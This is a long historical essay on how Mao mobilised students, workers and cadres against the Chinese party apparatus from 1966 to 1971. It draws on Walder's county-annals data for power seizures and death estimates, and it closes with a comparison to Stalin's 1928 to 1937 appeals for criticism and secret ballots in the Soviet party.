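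Walder used wall posters, student investigations, memoirs and university histories to reconstruct what 28 work teams did at 22 Beijing universities. Work teams protected the party leadership until the end of July at only two universities. At 13, a team eventually removed the whole leadership, and at the other seven, teams protected some senior officials while attacking others. The team at Peking University judged 694 officials, found only 53 completely reliable and put about two-thirds in the two worst categories. At Qinghua, 182 of 206 heads and deputy heads of offices, departments and party branches had to do manual labour under supervision. Student groups hostile to the work teams published some of these figures, but Walder's account does not rely on them alone.

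Mao did not need students to purge universities, because party officials were already doing it. The party's work teams and the students clashed mainly over who was in charge. Many teams tried to stop students from beating and imprisoning suspects. After the third week of June, teams that faced substantial opposition had orders to counterattack, and they accused many students who defied them of opposing the party. Those students badly needed someone with the power to overrule the verdict, which Mao had.

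In July Mao took a well-publicised swim in the Yangzi at Wuhan, returned to Beijing and demanded that the teams leave. When they withdrew, the party lost its usual way of directing a campaign from outside a workplace or school. Student activists dominated the committees that the teams left behind.

### Mao's poster and the Sixteen Points

On 4 August, in his *Interjection At Enlarged Meeting Of CCPCC Standing Committee* (1966), Mao compared the party's treatment of students with that of the warlords and the Nationalists. He also called Nie's poster the "Paris Commune manifesto of the 1960s", after the revolutionary city government of 1871. The next day he wrote his own poster, *Bombard the Headquarters (My Big-Character Poster)* (1966), in which he accused "some leading comrades" of having imposed "a bourgeois dictatorship" over the previous fifty days. He did not name Liu, but Liu had run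 the work teams during roughly that period. Until then, party members could treat an attack on the leadership as an attack on the party, but now the party's chairman had attacked the leadership himself.

The Central Committee was meeting at the time. Members of the Cultural Revolution Group and teachers and students from Beijing attended, according to the communiqué in Peking Review (1966). Liu fell from second to eighth in the party's ranking, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, took second place. Mao still needed the committee's formal approval for this, even while he encouraged the public to distrust its members.

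On 8 August the committee adopted the rules known as the Sixteen Points, which Peking Review published as *Decision of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1966). Like Mao's Twenty-Three Articles of 1965, they mainly targeted people in authority inside the party who were "taking the capitalist road". Officials could not act against students over problems that arose in the movement, except for serious crimes such as murder and arson. Schools, factories and villages were to have permanent Cultural Revolution committees, with elections modelled on the Paris Commune and a right to recall members.

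The Sixteen Points also kept a good deal of party control. Like the Twenty-Three Articles, they left party committees to lead the movement, and those committees would decide whom the press could criticise by name. The army would follow its own Military Commission, and production was to continue. The rules described most cadres as good or comparatively good and told people to argue by reasoning, without force. Local secretaries and the students trying to overthrow them could therefore both find a sentence in the document to justify almost anything they did.

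### Rallies, trains and the Mao cult

On 18 August about a million people gathered in Tiananmen Square, where Mao put on the armband of the Red Guards, the new student organisations. According to Peking Review, he told Lin Biao that the movement had "indeed mobilized the masses". About 12 million people attended the eight rallies Mao held by the end of November. A film of the first rally reached roughly 100 million people within a month.

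Many of those who attended came by train. From September the government gave travelling students free transport, food and lodging so that they could exchange revolutionary experience. Mao had complained on 4 August about rules that kept students in different schools apart, which he called "madness". Travel weakened local officials' control over whom students met and what they heard. Red Guards from Beijing could arrive in a provincial city and attack its leaders, who had no say over the visitors' grades or jobs. Mao still needed railway staff to run the trains and local offices to house the visitors, so he was using one part of the state to help students attack another.

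The rallies relied on a personality cult that had been growing for years. Kraus (2012), in *The Cultural Revolution*, writes that the public believed Mao acted for the good of China and that radicals exploited their respect for him. The army had produced the Little Red Book, a collection of Mao's quotations arranged by topic, and printers turned out 350 million copies by December 1967. In earlier campaigns, local cadres usually told villagers what Mao wanted. With the book, a Red Guard could look up a quotation and use it to argue with a cadre.

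Young people were an obvious audience for such an appeal. Singer (1971), in *Educated Youth and The Cultural Revolution in China*, argues that they had grown up on Mao's ideas and knew little of the bad results of applying them. The claim that they knew little of the results is less convincing for those who had gone hungry in 1960. Singer adds that many young people resented older officials for monopolising power and failing to live up to their own ideals.

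The rallies also gave Mao a visible popular mandate. Kraus thinks their intensity helped convince wavering leaders not to resist. But the cult was a poor way to give detailed instructions. Rival groups could all quote Mao and believe they were obeying him, which made it hard for him to stop them from fighting.

### Keeping the police and the army out

In August students demonstrated in Guilin, Xi'an, Lanzhou, Baotou and elsewhere, and party and government offices asked for soldiers to guard their buildings. In response, the PLA General Staff and General Political Department's *Regulations Forbidding the Use of Military Force* (1966), circulated on 21 August, forbade troops to suppress the students or even fire blanks at them. Local authorities could now mobilise soldiers only with permission from the Central Military Commission, which Mao chaired. Officials who tried to hide on military premises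 had to go back and face their accusers.

The next day a central directive barred the police from interfering with the Red Guards and threatened to label officers who disobeyed as counter-revolutionaries. Xie Fuzhi, the national police chief, often excused Red Guards' crimes. Together the two orders removed local officials' main means of defending themselves by force. They also made Mao more dependent on Lin Biao and the army, because no other organisation could restore order if the students got out of control.

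Students had already been violent before these orders. On 8 June, three of them at a Beijing middle school beat a teacher for three hours and stopped only when their club broke, according to The China Project's *Mao's Cultural Revolution turns deadly* (2023). But the killing grew much worse once Mao publicly supported the Red Guards and the police stood aside. 1,772 people died in Beijing during what Chinese people call Red August. For *Student Attacks Against Teachers* (2001), Wang interviewed hundreds of teachers and students from 96 schools and found that students had murdered 27 educators. Other educators killed themselves after being tortured.

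### Why the first Red Guards attacked teachers

Few of these victims held the kind of power that Mao said he wanted to attack, largely because of who the first Red Guards were. Singer believed that frustrated students from poor peasant families joined first, but later accounts trace the first group to children of senior officials. Education About Asia dates that group's founding to 29 May, at the middle school attached to Qinghua University.

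The party had given every family a class label, which children inherited. Officials' children belonged to the favoured "red" families. The five "black" categories ranked lowest and included former landlords and the people the party had condemned as rightists in 1957. The first Red Guards could confirm their high standing by attacking "black" families, while turning on the party would have endangered their parents.

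Teachers were also safer to attack than party secretaries. The press had been denouncing "bourgeois" scholars for months, and China Heritage's *Mao Zedong's Monsters and Demons* says a *People's Daily* editorial of 1 June treated the party's enemies as little more than subhuman. Anyone who attacked a party secretary had to guess whether Mao still trusted him, and work teams had just punished some of the students who guessed wrong in June.

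The best evidence that family background shaped later loyalties comes from high schools in Guangzhou. Researchers who questioned émigrés in Hong Kong estimated that students from favoured families were five times more likely to join the faction that defended the existing leadership, and that students from less favoured families were three times more likely to join its opponents. Émigrés may not have been typical, but the difference is large.

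At Beijing's universities, by contrast, the leaders of the two main student factions came from the same backgrounds, as Walder (2010) found in *Fractured Rebellion*. They had made opposite choices about the work teams in June and July. Those who cooperated were left in charge of their schools, while those who clashed with the teams had to clear their names. Each side then fought to defend its choice, sure that it was doing what Mao wanted.

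### The change of October

In October the radicals around Mao made this quarrel the centre of the campaign, denouncing Liu and Deng's handling of the students as the "bourgeois reactionary line". The leadership ordered that students condemned by work teams be cleared, and Liu and Deng had to criticise themselves before a conference of party leaders. Chen Boda also attacked the belief that children inherited revolutionary virtue from their parents.

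As a result, the meaning of rebellion changed, in the summary of Wu (2014), *The Cultural Revolution at the Margins*, from "good blood" to "the right to rebel". A student from a suspect family could now prove his loyalty by attacking party leaders, while a high official's son might have to defend his father. Some of the original Red Guards turned against the Cultural Revolution Group in December. In the universities, students who had opposed the work teams prevailed, and their main rivals' citywide organisation broke up within four months of its founding.

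Because of the change, local party leaders lost the protection of loyal students, and Mao gained followers with a strong reason to continue. If the old officials regained their authority, they could revive the accusations they had made against them in June. The rebels therefore depended much more on Mao than the officials' children had, and he could count on them to attack people those children would have spared.

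### Factories and "Big Democracy"

The leadership moved more cautiously in factories, where unrest could stop production. In September the premier, Zhou Enlai, issued instructions to combine revolution with production. Party committees set up the first Cultural Revolution committees in factories, according to Cosmonaut's *The Rise and Fall of Participatory Management in the People's Republic* (2026), so managers could again supervise the people meant to criticise them. But workers could cite the Sixteen Points against those managers.

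In November Wang Hongwen, a Shanghai factory worker, helped found a citywide organisation of rebel workers. The city's party committee would not recognise it, but Zhang Chunqiao of the Cultural Revolution Group did, and Mao supported him. On 9 December new central rules allowed workers throughout China to form their own organisations, provided they kept up production. Party committees lost their monopoly on organising workers. Extending the campaign to workers was riskier than closing the schools, because Mao still needed them to keep the factories running.

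Mao called this kind of participation "Big Democracy". In his chapter *Big Democracy*, the sociologist Joel Andreas explains that Mao contrasted it with more orderly and institutional forms. Workers could form rebel groups that were independent of the party organisation and loyal only to Mao. These groups accused cadres of abusing power, seeking privileges and suppressing criticism. Almost all local party cadres in the factories lost their posts. Andreas argues that the experience had lasting effects on how cadres behaved.

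Mao had learned from the failure of 1957. *The Brief, Tumultuous History of "Big Democracy" in China's Factories* compares the two episodes using articles in the *People's Daily* and interviews with workers and cadres. It finds that the two were alike and differed sharply from Mao's other mass campaigns, but that the 1966 strategy was better at making cadres face criticism. Critics in 1957 had no lasting organisation, and cadres could present them as members of the old elite attacking communist rule. In 1966 rebels had organisations and Mao's protection, and the old elite was also a target. Attacks on former landlords and "bourgeois" teachers distracted from Mao's main target, but they also made it harder for officials to dismiss the whole movement as a revolt by the party's old enemies.

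This was a gain in independence, though "democracy" overstates it. Workers could accuse a factory director of arrogance, but the leadership did not allow them to organise for higher wages or choose a different national leader. If Mao changed his mind, they could be punished as the critics of 1957 had been.

### The dispute over Mao's motive

Many accounts describe the Cultural Revolution as Mao's attempt to recover personal power. The introduction to a teaching edition of *The Sixteen Points* (1966) presents it as an attack on his enemies in the leadership, above all Liu and Deng. Mao had been less active in economic policy after the famine, and Liu had allowed policies that Mao disliked. By one account, Liu told Mao in July 1962 that history would record both men's part in the starvation. In his 1966 poster, Mao mentioned the "Right deviation in 1962" and the wrong tendency of 1964, when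 Liu was directing the work teams of the Socialist Education Movement, which suggests that Mao had kept track of his grievances for years.

Other evidence suggests that Mao feared a new privileged class. In 1965, before the students rebelled, he wrote that officials who took the capitalist road were becoming "capitalists who suck the workers' blood". He had also worried for years about what would happen after his death. Singer cites a 1965 interview in which Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that young people might continue the revolution or abandon it. The foreword to Doolin's *The Role of the Red Guards and Revolutionary Rebels*, a CIA study, describes Mao's fears of "revisionism", a retreat from revolutionary principles, as well-founded.

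The party's official verdict also treats Mao as sincere. In its *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party* (1981), the Central Committee blamed him for the Cultural Revolution but described his error as that of a great revolutionary. This is weak evidence about his motives, because the party still drew much of its authority from Mao and had good reason to portray him as a mistaken idealist rather than a leader who had wrecked the country to stay in power.

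Some of the evidence fits both readings. Khrushchev, for instance, had changed Soviet policy and had denounced Stalin after Stalin's death, so when Mao warned of "persons like Khrushchev", he may have feared for socialism, for his own reputation, or for both. He probably did not separate these fears, since he judged other leaders' loyalty to socialism largely by whether they followed him.

The order of events suggests that personal rivalry does not fully explain Mao's actions. He removed Peng Zhen and three other powerful men before the Red Guards existed, and he demoted Liu before the first rally in Tiananmen Square. He could have stopped there, though he may still have feared Liu's supporters in the provinces, and Liu and Deng kept their seats on the Standing Committee. But most of the factory and school officials attacked that autumn posed no threat to his position. The wish to defeat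 Liu explains the timing and the first targets fairly well, but the fear of a new privileged class better explains why Mao kept widening the campaign after Liu had lost.

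## The collapse and rebuilding of local government in China, 1967–1971

In late 1966 students and workers were attacking party leaders in many Chinese cities, but most of those leaders still held office. On 6 January 1967, rebels in Shanghai declared that they had overthrown the leaders of the city, which ranked as a province. This was the first provincial power seizure (a rebel group's takeover of a government or party committee). On 22 January the *People's Daily* urged rebels across the country to do the same. Radio stations broadcast the call everywhere at once, because the central authorities had ordered them eleven days earlier to drop their own programmes and relay Beijing's.

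Walder and Lu (2017) explain in *The Dynamics of Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime* that the leadership meant power seizures to restore order. Rival groups were fighting in the streets of several large cities, and provincial governments had stopped working. A rebel alliance that claimed victory in Mao's name could take charge, with the army's help if necessary. This worked quickly in Shanghai. Elsewhere, the call to seize power brought down many governments that rebels had barely troubled before. About half of China's cities and counties had a power seizure by the end of January, and more than three-quarters by the end of March.

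Rebels usually summoned the local leaders to a mass meeting, made them sign an agreement handing over power, and announced the takeover by loudspeaker and handbill. They then took the leaders into custody and often beat or humiliated them in public.

### Counting events in local histories

Most of the governments that fell were in rural counties with few students or factory workers, so students and workers are unlikely to have overthrown them all. The sociologist Andrew Walder investigated their collapse using local annals, the kind of official county history that He and Wu used to count the victims of 1957. His *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014) covers 2,213 cities and counties, nearly every one in China outside Tibet.

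Walder's coders recorded when each place underwent a power seizure, when troops first intervened and when a new government took office. They also listed 14,313 other events, such as armed battles and persecution campaigns, with the date, type and any casualties. Two teams worked out the casualty totals separately. They disagreed in about a third of cases and went back to the original accounts to settle the differences. If an account described many deaths but gave no number, the coders entered zero. For 103 places, 86 of them in the southern region of Guangxi, Walder added figures from other sources, mostly secret party investigations.

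Walder later drew on a larger set of data, some 2,246 local histories that document close to 34,000 violent episodes, according to *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government*, a Stanford News interview about his book *Agents of Disorder*.

### Why officials turned on their superiors

In the counties, the people who seized power were often officials of the government they overthrew. By the end of February 1967, rebels had seized power in 69 percent of counties, but only 8.2 percent of counties had reported outside rebels invading government offices, compared with 58.3 percent of cities. The average county had about 6,500 workers outside agriculture and nearly 1,800 cadres, so cadres made up a much larger share of potential rebels there than in a city.

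The order in which governments fell also suggests that officials were responding to one another. Walder and Lu have exact dates for 1,106 power seizures. Before the call of 22 January, 47 percent of the county seizures came before the seizure in their prefecture, the level of government above, compared with 18 percent afterwards. A county was most likely to have a power seizure soon after its prefecture had one. Its distance from the prefecture made no difference once Walder and Lu accounted for this, and neither did the ratio of cadres to workers. If the strength of local student and worker groups had decided the timing, governments would probably have fallen more slowly and in a more scattered order.

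*Rebellion of the Cadres* (Walder, 2016) bases its account of the officials' motives on 18 volumes of party investigations into events in Guangxi. In the summer of 1966, party secretaries there had to find enemies among their own staff, since a secretary who found none might seem to be protecting them. Wuming county put 58 cadres under formal investigation and handed 29 of them over for public accusation. Those who escaped suspicion had good reason to show loyalty to their superiors. In September many joined the Scarlet Guards, groups that party committees set up to keep students away from office buildings and confidential files.

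In October Mao's ally Chen Boda condemned groups that protected local leaders. A cadre who had defended the party secretary in September could now be purged with him. He also could not resign and find other work, because the state was the only employer. In terms of the earlier punishment model, defending a superior had become riskier than denouncing him.

The Scarlet Guards soon collapsed. In Pubei county they changed their name and attacked the leaders they had been protecting. By the end of November, 520 of the 883 cadres and staff in Lingui county's offices had joined rebel groups. In Mengshan county the party secretary apologised to about two thousand cadres on 26 December, but the next day the head of the county's rural department called for the secretary's overthrow. At a second meeting, on 6 January, cadres threw the secretary off the stage.

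The call to seize power gave cadres another reason to hurry. In Nanning prefecture, some cadres wanted to ally with students and workers, but others argued that if they waited, outsiders might take over their offices and make matters "difficult to handle". They seized power by themselves the next day, so their motives included keeping outsiders out as well as bringing down their own leaders.

Mao's rule over officials had been harsh and highly centralised, which usually made them obedient. In 1967 the same harshness and centralisation led them to desert their superiors together, because they were all watching Beijing for signs of who would fall next and knew that people who chose the wrong side were harshly punished.

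### How much of the revolt came from below?

The historian Yiching Wu gives more weight to ordinary people. Wu's *The Cultural Revolution at the Margins* follows people who used Mao's campaign for their own purposes, including Shanghai workers with economic grievances and young radicals in Hunan who came to see officials as a new ruling class. On this view, a history that focuses on who occupied the county office leaves out much of what the rebels wanted.

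Walder's explanation is more convincing for the counties, where about 87 percent of the people in Walder and Lu's data lived. Thin county histories may have left out some student attacks on offices, but nearly 60 percent of counties reported Red Guards by the end of August 1966, so the compilers were not ignoring students altogether. The omissions would have to be very large to close the gap between 8.2 and 69 percent.

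The evidence about motives is weaker. The detailed accounts come from one region, and investigators wrote them in the 1980s to find out who was to blame for factional fighting and mass killings. Former rebels had good reason to tell the investigators that they had acted from fear rather than ambition.

The "inside-out" account of the collapse also fits the large cities less well. Students had been attacking city governments since the autumn, and workers joined them in November, although Stanford News quotes Walder as placing widespread student and worker revolts after the power seizures. In Guangxi's capital and in Guilin, rebel cadres seized power in alliance with students and workers. News of such revolts also helped to frighten cadres in counties where hardly anyone outside the government rebelled, so popular revolt contributed to the collapse there too.

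### The army and the factional war

With the party committees gone, Mao needed the army to keep order. He had kept soldiers out of the movement in August 1966, but by the end of March 1967 they had intervened in 70 percent of cities and counties. They were supposed to support the rebels, but officers had to choose between rival groups, and the groups they rejected often fought on.

This went wrong in Wuhan, a large industrial city on the Yangzi. Andreas's *‘Oppose Restoring the Old!’* uses interviews with 17 people involved in the upheavals there. Rebel workers had split into a moderate alliance, willing to cooperate with the army, and a radical one, which wanted full control of the factories. In February and March the army detained the radicals' leaders. Mao denounced the suppression of rebels in April, and the two alliances joined forces. Soldiers then backed the Million Heroes, a confederation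 of workers and cadres who defended the old party leadership. In July, its members kidnapped and beat envoys whom Mao had sent to settle the conflict. Mao removed the army units that had supported the Million Heroes, and the rebels took over the factories and took revenge on their opponents.

The army, Mao's last means of enforcing order, had taken one side in a local war and lost. Armed battles between rebel factions peaked across China that summer. These battles make up nearly a third of the events in Walder's 2014 data. Some factions took advanced weapons from arms factories. Walder told Stanford News that the fighting grew deadliest near the end in regions that had gone longest without a new government. He thinks each side attacked harder because it expected a settlement soon and could not count on a neutral party to enforce a ceasefire.

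The new governments, called revolutionary committees, combined the work of the party committee and the government. Their members were supposed to be army officers, experienced cadres and rebel representatives. Only 18 percent of cities and counties had a committee by the end of 1967, but 91.5 percent did by November 1968. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, nearly a quarter of the members were officers, including the chairman and vice-chairman. Rebel leaders and old cadres split the remaining seats equally. Nationally, the army had more power than its share of seats in Hubei suggests. Qian reports that men with military backgrounds headed 20 of the 29 provincial committees in 1968, and that the head of a committee usually made the important decisions.

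### Repression by the new governments

In the autumn of 1968 Mao told the rebel factions to disband, close their newspapers and hand in their weapons. By then, the revolutionary committees had begun a campaign called the Cleansing of the Class Ranks. They investigated former rebels and people with a suspect family background, political history or foreign connection. Some victims were executed after political trials, some died under interrogation, and others killed themselves. The One Strike, Three Anti campaign of 1970 killed fewer people but persecuted nearly two million, according to published figures.

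Walder sorted the reported casualties by who had caused them.

| Responsible | Events | Deaths | Victims of persecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels | 7,939 | 37,046 | 533,264 |
| Authorities | 5,752 | 130,378 | 9,496,112 |
| Unclear | 482 | 8,802 | 350,230 |

Rebels took part in more than half of the events, but the authorities caused 74 percent of the deaths and 91 percent of the persecution. Most of the people rebels killed died in factional battles. Rebel attacks on government offices, the activity closest to what Mao had asked for, account for 185 of the deaths, compared with 96,109 for the Cleansing of the Class Ranks alone.

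The worst killing came after the authorities had regained control, and most of it did nothing to stop the fighting. This contradicts the common picture of the Cultural Revolution as mob violence that soldiers eventually brought under control.

The annals could distort this comparison in either direction. Local governments compiled them after Mao's death, when the party was blaming the rebels for the chaos, so compilers had a motive to exaggerate what rebels did. But the annals could also undercount rebel violence, because a beating in a schoolyard may leave no record, while an official campaign leaves files and totals. The two sides also overlapped more than the table shows. Revolutionary committees included rebel leaders, so a faction that won seats on one could persecute its enemies as part of the government. Still, two internal party inquiries in the 1980s, which a Hong Kong magazine described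 in 1996, reportedly also attributed only about a quarter of deaths to rebels, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from the annals alone.

### How many people died

The annals give a total of 232,799 deaths, which is certainly too low. Some provinces told their compilers to describe the period only in general terms. Tianjin's annals list 343 deaths, while those of Beijing, a city of similar size, list 5,807. Jiangsu's local annals list a total of 3,877 deaths, but a separate official history of the province gives more than 30,000.

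To correct for this, Walder compared published figures with internal records. The table gives the main steps.

| Calculation | Deaths nationwide |
|---|---|
| Take the death rate in places whose annals report any deaths, and apply it to all of China | 309,091 |
| Assume that this is 26.7 percent of the true number, the average share published in 17 places outside Guangxi | 1.16 million |
| Apply the death rate from the internal records of those 17 places | 1.53 million |
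| Apply the death rate from Guangxi's internal records | 2.42 million |

Walder treats the last figure as an upper limit because Guangxi had exceptionally severe mass killings in 1968. The two figures above it give the estimate of 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths. A statistical model that allows for the length of each account and the policy of each province gives a wider range of about 0.9 to 2 million.

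The estimate depends heavily on 17 places out of more than two thousand. The 26.7 percent is an average of their separate reporting rates. The annals published only 15.5 percent of the places' combined deaths, and using that share in the second step would raise the estimate from 1.16 million to about 2 million. The party's two inquiries offer some reassurance. The first reportedly counted 1.2 million deaths in 1982, and a more thorough one reportedly counted 1.7 million in 1987. After learning of them, Walder settled on a figure near 1.6 million.

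Compilers were more willing to give numbers for other victims. The annals report about 13 million people who were imprisoned, beaten, driven from home, falsely accused or otherwise persecuted. Walder estimates the true number at 22 to 30 million, or 3 to 4 percent of the population. The death rate was about 2 per 1,000 people, well below the 5 to 7 per 1,000 that Walder gives for the Soviet Union's Great Terror of the late 1930s. But China's population was so much larger that more people may have died there.

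### The workers' last protest

Some rebels did not accept the end of their movement. From November 1968, workers in Shandong and then in at least a dozen other provinces protested under the slogan "Oppose restoring the old". In Wuhan, officers were rebuilding party committees and making decisions without the rebel members of the revolutionary committees. The city's two rebel alliances, which had been fighting each other, decided in March 1969 to work together.

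The rebels still controlled the Workers' Congress, an official body that had absorbed their organisations, and they used its newspaper to attack the army. They also wanted each factory's congress to answer to the citywide congress as well as to the factory's revolutionary committee, which would have given workers a source of authority that the officers did not control. On 27 April about 500,000 people reportedly attended a rally. Rebels took power again in a reported 180 workplaces.

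The timing was bad for Mao, who was holding a party congress that April to mark the end of the upheaval. In May the leadership called rebel leaders and officers from Wuhan to Beijing and heard both sides for nearly two weeks. Mao then approved a directive that criticised the rebels for attacking the army and for placing their congress above the revolutionary committee. One of their leaders told Andreas that they could say nothing in reply because the centre and Mao had criticised them.

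The army could now punish the rebels freely. In November more than a thousand rebel leaders went to Beijing for "study", which meant six months of interrogation and political pressure. Thousands more went through similar sessions in their factories, and some spent years in detention.

Andreas argues that the rebels were partly independent. They organised themselves, no chain of command connected them to Beijing, and in 1969 they went against Mao's wishes, hoping he would change his mind. The protests are good evidence for this and for Wu's emphasis on what ordinary people wanted, but they also show that the rebels could not survive without Mao. As in 1957, Mao withdrew his invitation to criticise officials after people had accepted it, although this time they had organisations and half a million people in the street.

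### What happened to the officials

A power seizure usually removed the party secretary, the head of the government and most or all of their deputies. About 82 percent of cities and counties had a power seizure, so most of China's local leaders lost their posts, at least for a time. In some places, rebels attacked many more officials. In Mengshan, they put 132 leading officials through public accusation meetings, including two-thirds of those who worked in the county offices. Walder's data cover the fall of governments rather than individual careers, so they do not give a national total for officials removed.

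From about 1972, according to Qian, Beijing cleared many of the officials whom rebels had denounced or pushed aside and gradually returned them to local leadership. The army left its civilian posts at about the same time. Rebels had not produced enough trusted administrators to replace the old officials, and Mao no longer wanted soldiers to do the job.

Using Walder's data on 27 provinces between 1966 and 1969, Qian also finds that the public attacked the authorities more often, and with more deaths, in provinces where more people had died in the famine of 1959–61. For each extra percentage point of famine deaths, a province had about three more attacks a year. This link is statistically weak, but the link with deaths in the attacks is stronger. Provinces hit hard by the famine did not have more casualties from political conflict in general, which suggests that people were angry with officials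 in particular.

This seems to show that the public could identify officials who had governed badly. Red Guards brought Zhang Zhongliang, who had led Gansu during the famine, back from another province to answer for 1.3 million deaths. The famine-era leaders of Anhui and Henan died after Red Guards tortured them. But the central leadership had set the policies that these men carried out. Li Jingquan, the party secretary of Sichuan, was one of the first provincial leaders to be publicly denounced. His son later wrote that Beijing had repeatedly ordered Sichuan to send grain to other provinces. Critics reply that Li made the famine worse by taking grain so brutally. Even so, officials who had seen colleagues suffer for carrying out Mao's policy had little reason to think obedience was safe. Qian thinks directing anger at local officials helped Mao avoid blame for the famine.

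Qian also finds that attacks caused more casualties where the provincial leader had worked in the province longer, and fewer where he had more experience in the central government. Qian takes this as evidence that the public helped Beijing restrain officials with too much local power. In 1967, Mao similarly called the campaign "a large-scale inspection through the eyes of the masses". But a leader who had worked in a province longer may also have had more supporters there willing to fight back, which would raise casualties whether or not he had abused his power.

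None of this measures whether officials governed better afterwards. Events in Wuhan make Andreas's claim of lasting effects on factory cadres plausible, at least for a few years. After Mao criticised the army's representatives and removed them from factories in 1972, rebels revived the workers' congresses. In 1973–74 the rebels abducted officers and made them face the workers those officers had managed. Managers in Wuhan therefore had reason to be careful with their workers until the leadership crushed the rebel movement after Mao's death in September 1976.

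### What Mao gained and lost

Mao had complained that provincial party committees were "independent kingdoms" that ignored both the central leadership and the public. The power seizures broke up these committees within weeks. He also kept his rivals out of power and showed that he could bring down officials at any level, often with the help of their own staff. No earlier campaign had given him so much power over the party.

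Mao could not use that power to build the kind of government he wanted. Andreas sees the Cultural Revolution as the last of several experiments in which Mao tried to give people enough independence to criticise officials without losing central control. Between 1967 and 1969 he had to keep choosing between independence and control. Factions fought for control of cities when he supported the rebels, but when he supported the army, officers silenced the people who were supposed to supervise them.

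The army then became a danger to Mao, who feared, by Qian's account, that its commanders might eventually refuse his orders. In 1971 Lin Biao, by then Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash while fleeing to the Soviet Union after a failed plot to kill Mao. Mao purged the generals connected with Lin and turned again to the civilian officials whom the rebels had overthrown. Within a few years of Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping and other veteran officials had taken over the leadership, expelled the remaining radicals from the party and put them on trial.

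## Stalin's and Gorbachev's appeals over the Soviet party apparatus

The Soviet Communist Party governed its provinces through regional first secretaries. Each ran a party committee that controlled the region's farms, newspapers and main jobs. Moscow appointed the secretaries but relied on them for much of its information. Joseph Stalin and Mikhail Gorbachev both invited ordinary members and citizens to criticise the secretaries, and both used secret ballots. Stalin ended up with more power over the party, while Gorbachev lost control of the party and then of the country.

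### Criticism from below, 1928

In December 1927 a party congress completed the defeat of Stalin's rivals on the left. The following April, in *The Work of the April Joint Plenum of the Central Committee*, Stalin (1928) warned Moscow party workers that, with no opposition left, the party might stop noticing its own mistakes. His remedy was "self-criticism". The Insider explains that, despite its name, this at first meant criticising one's superiors without forming a political opposition.

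Stalin presented criticism from workers as a way to get information. The leadership had been surprised that winter by a grain shortfall of 130 million poods (about 2.1 million tonnes) and by the Shakhty affair, in which the police accused mining engineers of five years of sabotage. He said a dozen leaders were bound to overlook things, but millions of workers on the watch would overlook much less. He also understood that people kept quiet because they feared being punished or looking ridiculous, so he said the party should welcome criticism that was "even only 5 or 10 per cent true".

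Much of the criticism came from worker correspondents, ordinary employees who wrote to newspapers about their own factories. Villages had correspondents too. At one newspaper in Saratov, on the Volga, the number of letters rose from 890 to 2,332 in 1928.

Stalin's standard of truth suits an editor who checks each letter before printing it, but it is dangerous if an accusation can lead straight to dismissal or arrest. Stalin cited the Shakhty affair as proof of what officials failed to notice, but it was a poor example because the police had largely invented the sabotage.

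Stalin also controlled what counted as criticism. It had to strengthen Soviet rule, and he said its purpose was to preserve the top leaders by keeping them in touch with the public, not to find new ones. On 8 June Stalin (1928) attacked Aleksandr Slepkov, a follower of his next rival, Nikolai Bukharin, for writing about self-criticism without mentioning bureaucracy. By 26 June he was already warning against misuse of the slogan, in *Against Vulgarising the Slogan of Self-Criticism* (1928). Miasnikov (1930), in *The Latest Deception*, called the campaign a fraud by bureaucrats who had already sent thousands of critics to prison or into exile. Miasnikov was a bitter opponent whom the party had expelled, but workers deciding whether to write to a newspaper also had reason to consider how earlier critics had been treated.

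### A public discussion and a secret ballot

The next large invitation came in 1936, when the government published a draft constitution and asked for comments. According to *Stalin's Constitution* (Lomb, 2018), an estimated 42 million people took part in meetings over six months and proposed more than 43,000 changes, few of which affected the text. In the Kirov region, which Lomb studied, collective farmers used the discussion to complain about local government, and Moscow welcomed this within limits because it helped to find faults there. But local officials ran the meetings and wrote up the results, and members of the Central Committee grumbled that many officials did this carelessly.

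A secret ballot was harder for officials to filter. At a Central Committee meeting in February and March 1937, Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief of Leningrad, criticised regional secretaries for filling their committees by appointment. The meeting ordered new elections throughout the party, in which members would vote in secret on each candidate separately and could challenge any name. The Evening Post's *Communist Party* (1937) reported in New Zealand that the Soviet press had hailed the change as a landmark. The secretaries were less pleased, and on 20 March Ukraine's party leader, Stanislav Kosior, checked whether Moscow really meant it. In *A coded telegram from Stalin to Kosior in Kiev*, Stalin (1937) replied that all elections must use secret voting.

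Manning (1984), in *Government in the Soviet Countryside in the Stalinist Thirties*, studies Belyi, a district north-west of Moscow with 67,268 inhabitants and only 239 party members and candidate members. The records survive because German troops captured the archive in the war. Manning describes the party elections as freewheeling. Members criticised Stogov, the head of the district government. In June a village chairman complained that the criticism had led to nothing, but people in his village had concluded that Stogov was a kulak (a rich peasant, and so a class enemy) and that they need not obey him.

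So Stogov kept his post for the time being but lost some of his authority, which was a problem for a government that needed him to collect food. The 1937 harvest was the best yet recorded, at 97 million tonnes of grain, up from 60 million the year before, but Belyi delivered less milk, meat and flax than in 1936. Moscow had weakened its local officials in other ways too. They now needed a court order to seize a peasant's property, and collective farmers had more say in choosing farm chairmen. Early in 1937 farmers in Belyi removed 40 chairmen, 19 percent of the total, without asking district officials.

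Arrests removed higher officials faster than voting could. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk finds in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015) that of the 58 first secretaries of republics and regions, 24 had lost their posts by July 1937, 11 more lost theirs that month, and almost all had gone by the end of the year. The police usually arrested them and then had them shot. Stalin criticized Anton Vainov of Yaroslavl fairly mildly in March. By May Vainov had lost nearly all his duties, and in June the police arrested him.

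The constitution had also promised free elections to the soviets, the councils that formally governed the country, at the end of 1937. For much of the year, people in Belyi expected a choice of candidates, and some local communists said openly that they might lose. In October, well into the election campaign, the national authorities ruled that each seat would have a single approved candidate.

### Peasants against their bosses

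Courts gave villagers another chance to accuse officials. In the first seven months of 1937, the authorities staged public trials in several districts after peasants complained that officials were still seizing property unlawfully. At Lepel, in Belarus, a court sentenced several district leaders to between six months and two years for "terrorising" peasants, according to the press report *Peasant Abuses in Russia Get Court Airing*. The state had decided to grow flax on unsuitable land, and when the crop fell short of the required deliveries, local officials searched huts and took food and clothing instead. The court punished only the officials who had carried out the policy, not those who had set it, much as Red Guards later punished provincial leaders for Mao's famine.

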